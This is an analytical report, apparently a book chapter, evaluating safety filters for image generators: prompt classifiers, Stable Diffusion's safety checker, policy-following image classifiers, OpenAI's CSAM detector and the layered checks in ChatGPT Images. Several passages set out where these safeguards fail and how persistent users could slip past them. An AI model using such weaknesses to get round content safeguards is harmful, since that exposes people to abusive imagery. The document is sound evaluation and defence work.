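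*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a word list with another trained classifier, NSFW-T. Its benchmark has 6,432 risky prompts in 14 subcategories, grouped into six categories: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. The researchers generated two pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted how many prompts produced at least one risky picture. The table shows the results for five subcategories and the average of all 14.

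| Subcategory | No filter | Word list | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Bloody content | 67.6% | 11.6% | 26.1% |
| Disturbing content other than terrifying images | 78.9% | 29.4% | 39.3% |
| Logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% |
| Average of all 14 | 79.0% | 11.9% | 24.7% |

The paper gives the classifier's average as 17.0%, but the classifier's figures for the 14 subcategories average 24.7%. The 17.0% is probably a copying error, since it equals the classifier's result for the last subcategory and the other averages in the table match their subcategories.

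On these figures, the word list stopped about 85% of the prompts that would otherwise have produced a risky picture, and the classifier stopped about 69%. Combining both with two image filters lowered the average to 8.9%. The classifier did well on pornography but let most logo prompts through because it wasn't designed to detect copyright infringement.

The word list's better result is weak evidence about how well word lists work in general. Zhang and colleagues wrote this one for the benchmark, after finding that existing lists did not cover the benchmark's risks. They had also used GPT-4o to reword every prompt to make its meaning clear, and had removed prompts whose pictures did not show the intended harm. Both steps favour filters that look for words that signal harm.

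The benchmark also can't measure how often the filters refuse harmless requests, because all its prompts are risky. A filter that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. *OVERT* measures both refusals of harmless prompts and failures to refuse unsafe ones, with 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 unsafe ones in nine categories. The harmless prompts are designed to provoke refusals, so the refusal rates on them should be higher than in everyday use.

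### Comparing a prompt with forbidden concepts

A third kind of filter, like the one in *Disciplined Diffusion*, refuses a prompt if its numerical representation is too close to that of a forbidden concept, so it can catch a request that contains no forbidden word.

How well this works depends on what the numbers represent. An ordinary text encoder may place a news report about a crime close to a request to depict one because they share a subject. LatentGuard, described in *Not Safe for All* (2026), therefore converts the encoder's output into a second set of numbers designed for safety. Its developers used contrastive learning, which trains a network to place matching items close together and others far apart. The filter then flags a prompt if its similarity to any harmful concept exceeds a threshold, though the developer still has to think of the concepts in advance.

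*InGuard* (2026) tests a related design that needs no list of concepts. It attaches a small classifier to the generator's own text encoder. The encoder already processes the prompt, so the only extra computation is running the classifier, which has 6.8 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as either separate text classifier in the comparison. With the generator Qwen-Image-2512, the classifier's accuracy was 93.2% for pornography, 95.5% for gore and 98.2% for intellectual property.

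It wrongly flagged 4.97% of harmless prompts. Both separate classifiers had higher rates, but 4.97% would still be a lot for a popular service. If 1 prompt in 100 were harmful and the filter caught every one, there would be about five false flags for each correct one. *InGuard* handles a prompt according to its flags, so a flag does not necessarily lead to a refusal.

### Language models that apply a written policy

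The most flexible prompt filter is a language model that compares the request with a written policy, as in the first check on a ChatGPT image request. It can consider context, for example by allowing a picture of a wounded soldier for a history lesson but refusing one that shows the same wound to glorify the attack. In principle, a developer can change what it refuses by editing the policy, without collecting new training examples. But if the policy is vague, the model has to infer where the limit is.

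These models are slower. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a paper on chatbot filters, says that models such as Meta's Llama Guard are too slow for services that need an answer within 100 milliseconds. An image service can tolerate more delay, since users already wait for the picture. The paper puts the recall of the Llama Guard models at about 93% to 95% across harmful categories, but those figures are for chat messages, and recall might be higher or lower on image prompts.

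### Dutch, Chinese and mixed-language prompts

Filters can also work differently in different languages. For *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation*, Pladet (2024) of Delft University of Technology wrote 500 violent and 500 sexual prompts in English, with a Dutch version of each, and sent them to two generators. The table shows how many each generator blocked.

| System | Prompts | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
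| DALL·E 3 | Violent | 227 (45%) | 332 (66%) |
| DALL·E 3 | Sexual | 474 (95%) | 470 (94%) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Violent | 0 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Sexual | 288 (58%) | 57 (11%) |

DALL·E 3 was stricter with violent prompts in Dutch than in English, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. One possible cause is that DALL·E 3 translated foreign prompts into English and rewrote all prompts before drawing. Pladet used a tool that rates the toxicity of text and found that rewriting often made prompts milder, but not the violent Dutch ones. The figures cover more than the prompt filter, because OpenAI said at the time that it also checked every finished image.

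Stable Diffusion's filter, by contrast, checks only the finished picture, so it did not need to understand Dutch. It probably blocked less for sexual prompts in Dutch because the generator drew fewer explicit pictures from them. Pladet concluded that, in most of the comparisons, a lower blocking rate in one language did not mean more unsafe pictures.

Leng and colleagues gave Chinese prompts to two Stable Diffusion models and five multimodal models. The Stable Diffusion models could not interpret the prompts and produced nothing unsafe, but the multimodal models produced unsafe images. A filter that works only in English may therefore seem adequate until the developer switches to a generator that understands more languages.

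Many people also mix languages within a sentence. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of prompts from the Global South, found that about a quarter of the prompts flagged as unsafe in English were not flagged in their original mixed-language form.

### When the harm is not in the prompt

The prompt "car accident" was harmless, and the generator added the undressed woman because of what it had learned in training, so better language coverage would not have helped. To prevent such images by filtering prompts, Microsoft would have had to refuse every request for a car accident, including those from driving instructors and insurers.

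The filter and the generator can also interpret the same sentence differently, because they are usually separate programs that learned from different text. With DALL·E 3, they might have received different sentences, if the filter ran before the rewriting. A classifier like the one in *InGuard* avoids this mismatch by using the same numbers as the generator. It still has to predict the picture from those numbers, and the picture also depends on the random starting noise.

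Friedrich and colleagues ran prompts repeatedly and found that about 40% of the prompts produced both safe and unsafe pictures. For these prompts, a filter that always gives the same answer to the same prompt must either block the safe pictures or allow the unsafe ones.

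## Two published image classifiers: Stable Diffusion's safety checker and OpenAI's CSAM detector

An output filter checks each finished image, so it needs a classifier that can recognise harmful content. Developers rarely publish both the classifier and its error rates. The safety checker released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 is public code that anyone can run, but it has almost no documentation. OpenAI published test results for the CSAM classifier it released in November 2026, but offers the classifier only as a service to approved organisations.

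### How Stable Diffusion's checker decides

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the procedure from the code. CLIP first turns the finished picture into a vector v, as it did with LAION's images. The code also contains 17 stored vectors, c₁ to c₁₇, which CLIP had made from words or phrases for forbidden concepts. A picture of a naked person should therefore lie close to the vector for "nudity". The checker computes the cosine similarity between v and each stored vector, and replaces the picture with a black one if

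cos(v, cᵢ) > τᵢ for at least one i from 1 to 17,

where τᵢ is the threshold for that concept.

Three more vectors represent depictions of children. If the picture is close to any of them, the program makes the check stricter by lowering the 17 thresholds. In a hypothetical example, the program would allow a picture with a similarity of 0.195 to some concept if the threshold were 0.20, but would flag it if the threshold were lowered to 0.19.

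The code contains the vectors but not the words they encode. Rando and colleagues recovered the words and found that all 17 concepts were sexual, so the checker ignored violence and gore. The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the words to avoid exposing users to explicit material.

The checker also inherits odd associations from CLIP. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". A developer who tested the checker only on pictures of anonymous people would have missed this error.

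*Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, published by CompVis, the Munich research group that shared the checker, doesn't report how often the checker recognises nudity. The fields for training data, test data and results all contain only "More information needed". The only accuracy figures are for CLIP itself, on guessing the gender, race and age of people in photographs. CLIP was right about age around 63% of the time, which is discouraging because the checker is supposed to be stricter about children. People who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers can also switch the checker off.

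### Classifiers that read a written policy

To change what Stable Diffusion's checker blocks, a developer has to choose new vectors and thresholds. Newer classifiers are vision-language models, which take both an image and text as input, so a company can give them its policy in words.

*LlavaGuard*, the classifier used for most of the figures in the *No Safe Dose* experiment, returns a rating, a category and a short reason for each picture. Its default policy lists what a picture may and may not show in each of nine categories. A company can edit the lists, for example to allow cannabis in a country where it is legal. To teach the model to follow such edits, the developers took pictures that people had rated unsafe, edited the policy to permit the relevant category, and relabeled the pictures as safe. Without this training, the underlying model described pictures well but largely ignored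 the policy.

The smaller version of LlavaGuard takes 0.075 seconds to check an image on one graphics processor. At that speed, about 500 processors could check the 4 billion images that people create with OpenAI's services each week.

Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) puts the policy to the model as a question that it must answer with "Yes" or "No". The score comes from how likely the model considers each answer:

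score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of an answer's probability, and T and α are adjustable settings. With T = 1 and α = 0, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2 produces a score of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The company then chooses the threshold.

Google trained the ShieldGemma 2 classifier on about 10,000 generated pictures per policy and 120,000 real ones from the web. Gemini, another Google model, labeled them. Labeling with a model makes it quick to add a new policy, but ShieldGemma 2 may also have learned Gemini's mistakes.

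Google tested it on about 500 generated pictures for each of three policies. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall and the share of harmful pictures in each test set (39% for sexual content, 67% for dangerous content and 32% for violence). LlavaGuard and GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, received Google's policies too.

| Policy | Classifier | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
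|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | ShieldGemma 2 | 89.7% | 87.6% | 8% |
| | LlavaGuard | 98.9% | 67.2% | 31% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 97.7% | 68.3% | 29% |
| Dangerous content | ShieldGemma 2 | 91.9% | 95.6% | 9% |
| | LlavaGuard | 89.6% | 82.3% | 39% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 84.4% | 37% |
| Violence | ShieldGemma 2 | 90.4% | 80.3% | 10% |
| | LlavaGuard | 100% | 39.8% | 71% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 40.2% | 70% |

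The other two classifiers caught every violent picture but also flagged most of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma 2 missed about one violent picture in ten and flagged far fewer harmless ones. All three would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary pictures, since Google designed its generated images to be difficult.

The test also favoured Google's classifier, because the pictures came from Google's own pipeline and were labelled under Google's policy. A second test, on 603 pictures from the public collection UnsafeBench, shows more clearly how much the policy matters. Google relabelled the pictures under its own policies, and many that had counted as unsafe became safe. With its original policy, LlavaGuard flagged 87% of the pictures that did not break Google's rule on violence. With Google's policy, it flagged 60%. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 4%. Some of LlavaGuard's apparent errors therefore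 came from the difference in policies, but the model did not fully apply Google's policy when given it.

*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, measures this ability more directly by having a classifier judge the same material under different rules. The classifier checks the content against each active rule in turn. Although it was built for this task, it was right only 74% of the time when the rules changed, compared with 65% for a general vision-language model.

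Some classifiers accept pictures but are not meant for filtering generated images. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta model that checks conversations about images, including the user's picture and question and the chatbot's written reply. LlavaGuard's developers found it inadequate for judging pictures alone. Meta has since combined it with its text classifier in Llama Guard 4, which handles both multilingual text and text paired with pictures, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026).

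### How much the classifiers disagree

Friedrich and colleagues ran ShieldGemma 2, Llama Guard 3 Vision and Stable Diffusion's checker on the 7.85 million training images that LlavaGuard had passed. At least one classifier flagged 14.7% of the images, at least two flagged 1.0%, and all three flagged 0.1%. More than nine in ten of the flagged images were therefore flagged by only one classifier.

A developer who combines the three classifiers has to decide how many must flag an image before removing it. Requiring one flag would remove about a seventh of this dataset, while requiring two would remove a hundredth. In an output filter, the first rule would block many more harmless pictures, and the second would let through harmful ones that only one classifier can recognise.

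Comparing the classifiers with people gives a better idea of which one to trust. Leng and colleagues had two annotators label 400 generated pictures and settle their differences by discussion. OpenAI's moderation classifier matched the final labels 89.2% of the time, an older research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion 73.5%, and Stable Diffusion's checker 59.0%. Before the discussion, the annotators' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.786, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If each annotator called about half of the pictures unsafe, they initially gave the same label about 89% of the time, which is about as often as OpenAI's classifier matched the final labels.

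The LlavaGuard paper reaches the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's classifier, reporting that it performed poorly. The paper used different images and a different policy, so both results may be correct. A company choosing a classifier would have to test it on its own images and under its own rules.

The result also depends on who decides what counts as harmful. In *Going PLACES*, participants from the Global South collected generated pictures they considered harmful, and ShieldGemma 2 classified 55.5% of the pictures as safe. Some of this is expected, because ShieldGemma 2's default policies cover only three kinds of harm. But sexual content is one of the three, and sexually explicit pictures were the hardest for it to detect.

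### Offensive words inside the picture

Image generators used to draw illegible text. Newer ones can put a readable insult on a shop sign or a T-shirt, and classifiers trained on nudity and violence often miss it. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) used five models to generate pictures containing offensive words and tried three ways of detecting them.

| Generator | Visual detector | Stable Diffusion's checker | Text reader and toxicity classifier |
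|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Infinity | 9.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| FLUX | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |

Stable Diffusion's checker did better than the other visual detector, although it wasn't designed for this. The researchers attribute this to its use of CLIP, which learned to connect pictures with words. The third method extracts the text from the picture and checks it with a text classifier. It worked best on pictures from FLUX, which draws the clearest letters, but still missed 9% of them.

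The same text classifier had recognised every offensive word in the prompts, so a prompt filter would have done better in this experiment than any of the output filters. However, a prompt filter would not help with a phrase whose meaning depends on the picture. "Yellow fever" on a hospital sign means the disease, but next to people of a particular ethnic group it can be a sexual remark about them. A filter has to analyse the words and the scene together to tell the difference, and Google lists this as outside ShieldGemma 2's scope.

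### OpenAI's CSAM classifier and its training data

None of these classifiers is designed to identify CSAM specifically. OpenAI had previously used a classifier from Thorn on the files people uploaded to its products, to find abuse images too new for hash matching.

OpenAI released its CSAM classifier on 16 November 2026, free to organisations that it approves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that NCMEC helped to train, evaluate and design it. The classifier has a main signal for CSAM and another for whether the material may be AI-generated. OpenAI says no other widely available classifier offers the second signal.

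*Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build such a tool. A developer can train a classifier on confirmed CSAM, or combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age. The second method avoids handling illegal images, but it misses abuse that does not fit those two signals. It is also subject to the errors of both programs, and estimating age from a picture is difficult, as the attempts to remove children from training data showed.

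According to Rodriguez and colleagues, OpenAI's partnership with NCMEC let the company train and test its CSAM detector on access-controlled data from past cases. OpenAI therefore depends on data that others have gathered. If a group of children is rare or poorly labelled in those cases, the detector has less to learn from about that group.

OpenAI's (2026) model card covers the dataset's composition, label definitions and deduplication. Deduplication matters a great deal because abuse images circulate in many copies. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, the classifier can recognise the image from training, and the measured recall would then overstate its recall on new images.

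### Results on the test set

OpenAI first tested the classifier offline, on labelled images kept out of training. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says the results cover photographs and AI-generated material, with separate figures by age, race and sex. ROOST is a non-profit that makes free safety software, and its review tool Coop supported the classifier from the first day.

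Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of images tagged as showing Black people, roughly 2.5 to 4 times the miss rates for the other groups (9.7% to 15.5%).

Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the test contained very few such images. With only 100, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points, less than half the gap. The cause is unclear: the classifier may have seen too few Black children in training, or the images in this group may have differed in some other way, such as quality or the kind of abuse. The racial labels are also rough. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which is what an image classifier responds to.

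An average would have hidden this difference. If images tagged as Black made up 10% of a test set and the classifier caught 88% of the other images, its overall recall would be 85%. A company that saw only that figure would have no reason to send more images of Black children to human reviewers.

The classifier also did worse on the youngest children, according to ROOST. OpenAI had not tested it on video.

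### "48% fewer images flagged"

OpenAI then ran an online evaluation on images people had uploaded to its products. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones.

Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them were abusive.

| | Existing tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
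| Abusive | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless | 900 | 420 |
| Precision | 10% | 19.2% |

Precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9, whatever the initial precision, which is why OpenAI says a flagged image is about twice as likely to show abuse. Reviewers finish the queue in about half the time and see fewer images for each abusive one they find.

The comparison does not give the precision itself, which could have risen from 1% to 1.9% or from 40% to 77%. But if the two tools found the same number of abusive images, at most 52% of the old tool's flags were correct, because the new tool's precision cannot exceed 100%.

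The new classifier found about as many abusive images as the old tool with half the flags, which suggests that it is better at distinguishing abusive images from others. Raising the old tool's threshold would also have reduced the number of flags, but it would normally have missed some of the abusive images that the tool had been catching.

The result is much less informative about the images that both tools missed. If each found 100 abusive images, there might have been 110 in total, for a recall of 91%, or 1,000, for a recall of 10%. The offline test can measure recall because every image in it is labelled, but nobody has labelled all the uploads. If only a few uploads in a million were abusive, a random sample small enough to check by hand would probably contain none of them.

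The two tools may also have found different images. Suppose each found 100 abusive images and 80 were the same. The new classifier would have caught 80% of what the old one found. If its 100 images are also about 80% of all the abusive images, the total is about 125. If only 50 of the images were the same, the estimate would be 200. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two tools make independent mistakes, which is doubtful for classifiers trained on similar material. If both tend to miss the same images, the true total is higher than the estimate.

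According to ROOST, the card also warns that precision in real use can be very different from precision on the test set, so a company can't rely on the test-set figure to decide how many reviewers to hire.

The online evaluation used uploads, which include ordinary photographs. An image generator's output filter screens a different mix of images, so the 48% figure may not apply to it.

### Tests by fal, invideo AI and SafetyKit

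Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America gives one result from each.

- fal, which runs image and video models for other developers, had reviewers check the flags with high confidence scores. They confirmed 72% as CSAM that was not previously known.
- invideo AI, a video generator, banned the user in one of every four flagged cases.
- SafetyKit, which sells content moderation, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children.

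The first figure is a precision for the classifier's highest-confidence flags only. The second is also based on flags, but it counts bans, which depend on the company's rules and the evidence about the user. An image could be abusive without leading to a ban, or break a rule without being CSAM. The two figures therefore don't show that the classifier worked three times as well for fal as for invideo AI.

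Of the three figures, only SafetyKit's measures recall. It covers drawings and animations, so it cannot be applied to photographs or realistic generated images. The tests are still useful because other companies ran them on their own material. Without the number of images in each test, readers can't tell how precise the percentages are.

### Choosing the version to release

The model card also has a section on how OpenAI selected the classifier for launch. Different measures may favour different candidates. One version might have the highest overall recall but a wider gap between racial groups, while another might produce fewer false flags but miss more generated images. In the online comparison, OpenAI's choice kept detection about the same and halved the work for reviewers. A developer more worried about failing to detect children could have accepted the old number of flags and tried to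 find more abuse.

Organisations that use the classifier can make part of this choice themselves by setting a threshold. OpenAI approves only those that have staff who can review flagged images and a way to report CSAM to NCMEC. These conditions make sense given Amazon's million mistaken reports, most of which a human check would have stopped.

### Why nobody had published such a card before

Mitchell and others proposed model cards in 2019, and they have since been common in other areas of AI. François and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that child safety classifiers still had no model cards, although large platforms depended on these classifiers. Fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM existed, and most platforms that named a supplier used Thorn or Google. With so few suppliers, customers could not insist on test results by threatening to switch.

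The first company to publish also takes risks, because its figures show how many abused children its product misses and there are no competitor's figures to compare them with. Rodriguez and colleagues also cite fear of legal liability. A developer can't lawfully hold the test images, so it needs a partner such as NCMEC to produce any figures.

Another objection is that offenders could learn from a published weakness. François and colleagues reply that secrecy alone is a poor defence, because people who want to evade a system find its faults anyway, and a platform that knows about a weakness can add other safeguards. This is persuasive for broad results such as recall by age group, but would be less so for examples of specific images a classifier misses, which a card does not need to include.

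Both articles come from people who had campaigned for such cards, and François is the founding president of ROOST, OpenAI's launch partner. Their praise is therefore not disinterested, but they did give prominence to the racial gap, the least flattering result in the card.

Rodriguez and colleagues say the card gives organisations what they need to use a CSAM classifier well, for instance by arranging extra review where it is weak. Researchers can investigate why the classifier protects Black children less well and check whether the next version does better. Customers of Thorn and Google can ask for the same figures. Switching away from OpenAI's classifier because of the gap would be a mistake, since other classifiers may have a larger, unpublished gap.

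An independent test is the main thing missing. OpenAI designed the evaluation and reported the results, and outsiders cannot repeat it without access to the images. The card itself calls for shared, independent benchmarks. François and colleagues propose that an organisation such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation keep a secure collection of verified images. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive error rates by type of material and demographic group, without seeing the images. ROOST has begun its own research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

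## ChatGPT Images: what several layers of checks catch together

An output filter adds to a prompt filter only to the extent that it catches cases the prompt filter misses, and measuring this requires running both on the same requests. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and published the counts in April 2026.

OpenAI released the current version, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's web page for its safety documents, lists a system card for it. The cards for Images 2.0 and for Images 2.5, from September, describe nearly the same sequence of checks and give results for them.

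### The order of the checks

In the September version, a language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it finds a violation. In April, text classifiers did this job. A request that passes goes to the image system, where a safety reasoning model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, checks the text and any pictures the user has uploaded. If it finds a violation in either, the system generates nothing. Otherwise, the system generates the picture, and the same model checks it before the user sees it.

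For Images 2.5, OpenAI also lists a check that analyzes the prompt and the uploaded pictures together, meant to catch malicious edits. A photograph of a politician and the instruction "add handcuffs" are each harmless on their own, but together they produce a fake picture of an arrest.

The reasoning model also enforces a policy on biological risk. Because Images 2.0 can draw detailed infographics with a lot of text, OpenAI prompted it for ones that might help a novice make dangerous substances, then had a bioweapons expert assess them. The expert found a few accurate enough that they could possibly help. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on 772 images of this kind, but described its recall and precision only as "comparable" to those of its text filters. After images are shown, automated systems and human reviewers also look for repeated misuse involving biological risk and can suspend accounts.

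### What each check caught

For the main test in its *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce pictures that violate its policies. It generated a picture for each prompt, and an automated grader judged every picture ten times. The consensus of these judgements was that 685 pictures (22.0%) violated the policies. OpenAI then determined which of the 685 each check would have stopped.

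In the test, the model generated a picture even when the prompt check would have refused the request. OpenAI could therefore score both checks on the same cases, which an outside tester can't do.

The image check caught 598 of the 685 (87.3%) and the prompt check 529 (77.2%). At least one of them caught 658 (96.1%). These totals determine the rest:

| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it | Total |
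|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image check missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

With the image check alone, 87 violating pictures would have reached users. The prompt check had lower recall, but it reduced that number to 27.

If the two checks failed independently, the share that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates:

(87 / 685) × (156 / 685) = 2.9%

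That is about 20 pictures, seven fewer than the actual 27 (3.9%). Some overlap would be unsurprising, because the reasoning model checks both the text and the picture, and an error in how it interprets the policy could affect both decisions. Some kinds of harm may also be hard to recognise in both text and pictures.

The evidence for overlap is weak, though. Two independent checks would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. In the model's thinking mode, which the same card also covers, the checks together missed 58 pictures, where independent checks would be expected to miss 56. Any overlap in OpenAI's test was therefore small. It could be much larger for a persistent user, who changes a request until it gets past every check.

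### Fewer bad pictures and lower recall in thinking mode

In thinking mode, the system reasons about the request and can search the web before it generates an image. OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once in this mode because the first run produced too few violating images to measure recall well.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
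| Recall of the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode produced less than a third as many violating pictures per prompt, but the checks missed about three times as large a share of them. Users would therefore have seen nearly the same share of violating pictures in either mode.

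At the standard mode's rates, 6,944 attempts would have produced about 1,530 violating pictures, and the checks would have missed about 60 of them. Thinking mode produced 464, of which the checks missed 58. That is over a thousand fewer violating pictures, but the checks would have stopped nearly all of those anyway.

OpenAI attributes the lower number of violating pictures to training the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe one, so the user gets a harmless picture on a related subject. It calls this method safe completions. It doesn't explain the lower recall. The most likely reason is that the model and the checks recognise the same obvious cases. Once the model has redirected those, the remaining violations are mostly subtle and harder for any filter to catch.

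Thinking mode may also add harmful details itself. It can expand a short prompt with material from the web, and a check on the user's words doesn't cover details that the system adds later. This would fit the drop in recall, which was 29 percentage points for the prompt check and 10 for the image check. The published figures can't separate the two explanations.

Thinking mode would look more dangerous if judged by recall alone, and far safer if judged only by the rate of violating pictures. In practice, it gives the user a usable picture more often, and if the checks stopped working, 6.7% of the pictures from these prompts would be harmful instead of 22.0%.

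### Harmless requests refused by mistake

These recall figures all concern violating pictures. Of the 3,112 pictures in standard mode, 2,427 did not violate the policies, and the April card does not show how many of those the checks would have blocked. Its headline result is that 99.1% of the prompts led to a "safe output", meaning the picture was either harmless or blocked.

OpenAI has previously measured how often its safeguards wrongly flag or refuse acceptable content. Its 2023 card for DALL·E 3 gave a false positive rate for the classifier that detected racy images. In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) introduced an image generator built into the chat model GPT-4o. Its safety document reportedly compared the system with and without refusals by the chat model, which can decline a request before any image is made. Adding these refusals raised the score for safe output from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered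 the score for avoiding over-refusal from 0.941 to 0.856.

If the scores are shares of responses, unsafe responses fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, a reduction of about a third, while over-refusal rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm being prevented. A company would accept many mistaken refusals to prevent one sexual image of a child, but probably not to prevent one tasteless cartoon.

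Neither the Images 2.0 card nor the Images 2.5 card includes an over-refusal score. In the September results, the main 2.5 model blocked slightly fewer of the test prompts than Images 2.0 had (21.9% compared with 23.1%) and produced more harmless pictures, so its lower rate of unsafe pictures didn't come from blocking more. But all the prompts in that test were meant to cause violations, so the results can't show how often someone with an ordinary request, such as an anatomy teacher or a political cartoonist, gets a refusal.

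### Sexual content and wrongdoing

The September card breaks the results down by policy, which the April card did not. The table shows some of these results for Sunburst, the main 2.5 model. The last column is calculated from the two before it and approximates the checks' combined recall, assuming every blocked request would have led to a violating picture.

| Policy | Harmless picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Blocked share of unsafe cases |
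|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| All policies | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

Nearly all the protection against sexual content came from the checks. With the hate prompts, the model usually drew something harmless, so there was much less for the checks to catch. Either the model handles such requests well or many of the test prompts were not very effective at eliciting hateful images.

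The checks did worst on wrongdoing, a category that covers violent and nonviolent offences. They let through more than a fifth of the unsafe cases in this category, which the overall figure of 95% doesn't show. The estimate is rough because the test was probably small. The percentages fit 245 wrongdoing prompts, with 25 blocked and 7 unsafe pictures shown.

Neither card has a separate result for edits of uploaded photographs. In September, OpenAI counted image-based requests in an "other" category, together with religious satire, compromising pictures of real people and attempts to get around the safeguards. These figures therefore don't measure how well the checks stop someone from altering a photograph of a classmate.

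### Two different failure rates for Images 2.0

In the April test, 0.87% of the prompts given to Images 2.0 in standard mode led to an unsafe picture that the checks would have missed. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 again in September as a baseline for the new models, and the rate was 1.64%. With about 3,100 prompts in each test, these rates amount to about 27 unsafe pictures in April and 51 in September, a difference too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grading or the safeguards between the tests, but it doesn't discuss the discrepancy in the September card.

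Comparing figures across the two cards can therefore reverse the result. Sunburst's 1.09% is better than the 1.64% for Images 2.0 in the same test, but it looks worse than the 0.87% for Images 2.0 in April.

Even within the September test, none of the differences in how often unsafe pictures were shown is statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes and calculates how often chance would produce a split at least that uneven. For sexual content, the rate fell by a factor of four, from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst, but these percentages fit 4 and 1 unsafe pictures out of 193 prompts. If the five pictures came from five different prompts, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time.

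The new models may still be safer. Unsafe pictures are so rare in the test that only a large improvement would stand out. Measuring progress at failure rates around 1% requires many more prompts, especially in the smaller categories.

### Prompts, policy and grader

These rates depend on prompts and a policy that OpenAI wrote itself. A set of prompts with more obvious requests would have given the checks higher recall. OpenAI had also recently changed how it applies the policy. The April card describes a move from checking pictures against a list of forbidden categories toward judging the "real harmful-output risk". This may be sensible, because a picture can fit a forbidden category without doing any harm. But it also changes which pictures count as violations, so the 2026 results can't be compared directly with those for GPT-4o.

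The choice of grader also affects recall, which is calculated only over the pictures that the grader labels as violating. Any harmful pictures that both the grader and the safety checks miss are therefore left out, which inflates the result. If there were 50 such pictures in the April test, including them would lower the combined recall from 658 out of 685 (96.1%) to 658 out of 735 (89.5%). Judging each picture ten times reduces random errors, but not mistakes that the grader makes every time. OpenAI acknowledges in the September card that automated labels may contain errors, but neither card reports how often the grader agrees with people.

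The results also can't be used to calculate how many harmful pictures people create in real use, as OpenAI warns, because the test prompts are much more harmful than ordinary ones. If 1 in 1,000 of the 4 billion pictures people create each week came from a prompt like those in the tests, a failure rate of 0.87% would mean about 35,000 unsafe pictures a week, and 1.64% would mean about 66,000. Only OpenAI can estimate the true proportion, but outside testers can choose their own prompts and judge the pictures themselves.

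### What Google and Runway have published

Google's *ShieldGemma 2* reports how often the classifier flags harmless pictures, which OpenAI's recent cards don't. However, Google tested a single classifier that other developers can use, so the results don't show how often Google's own image service refuses a harmless request or displays a harmful picture after all its checks.

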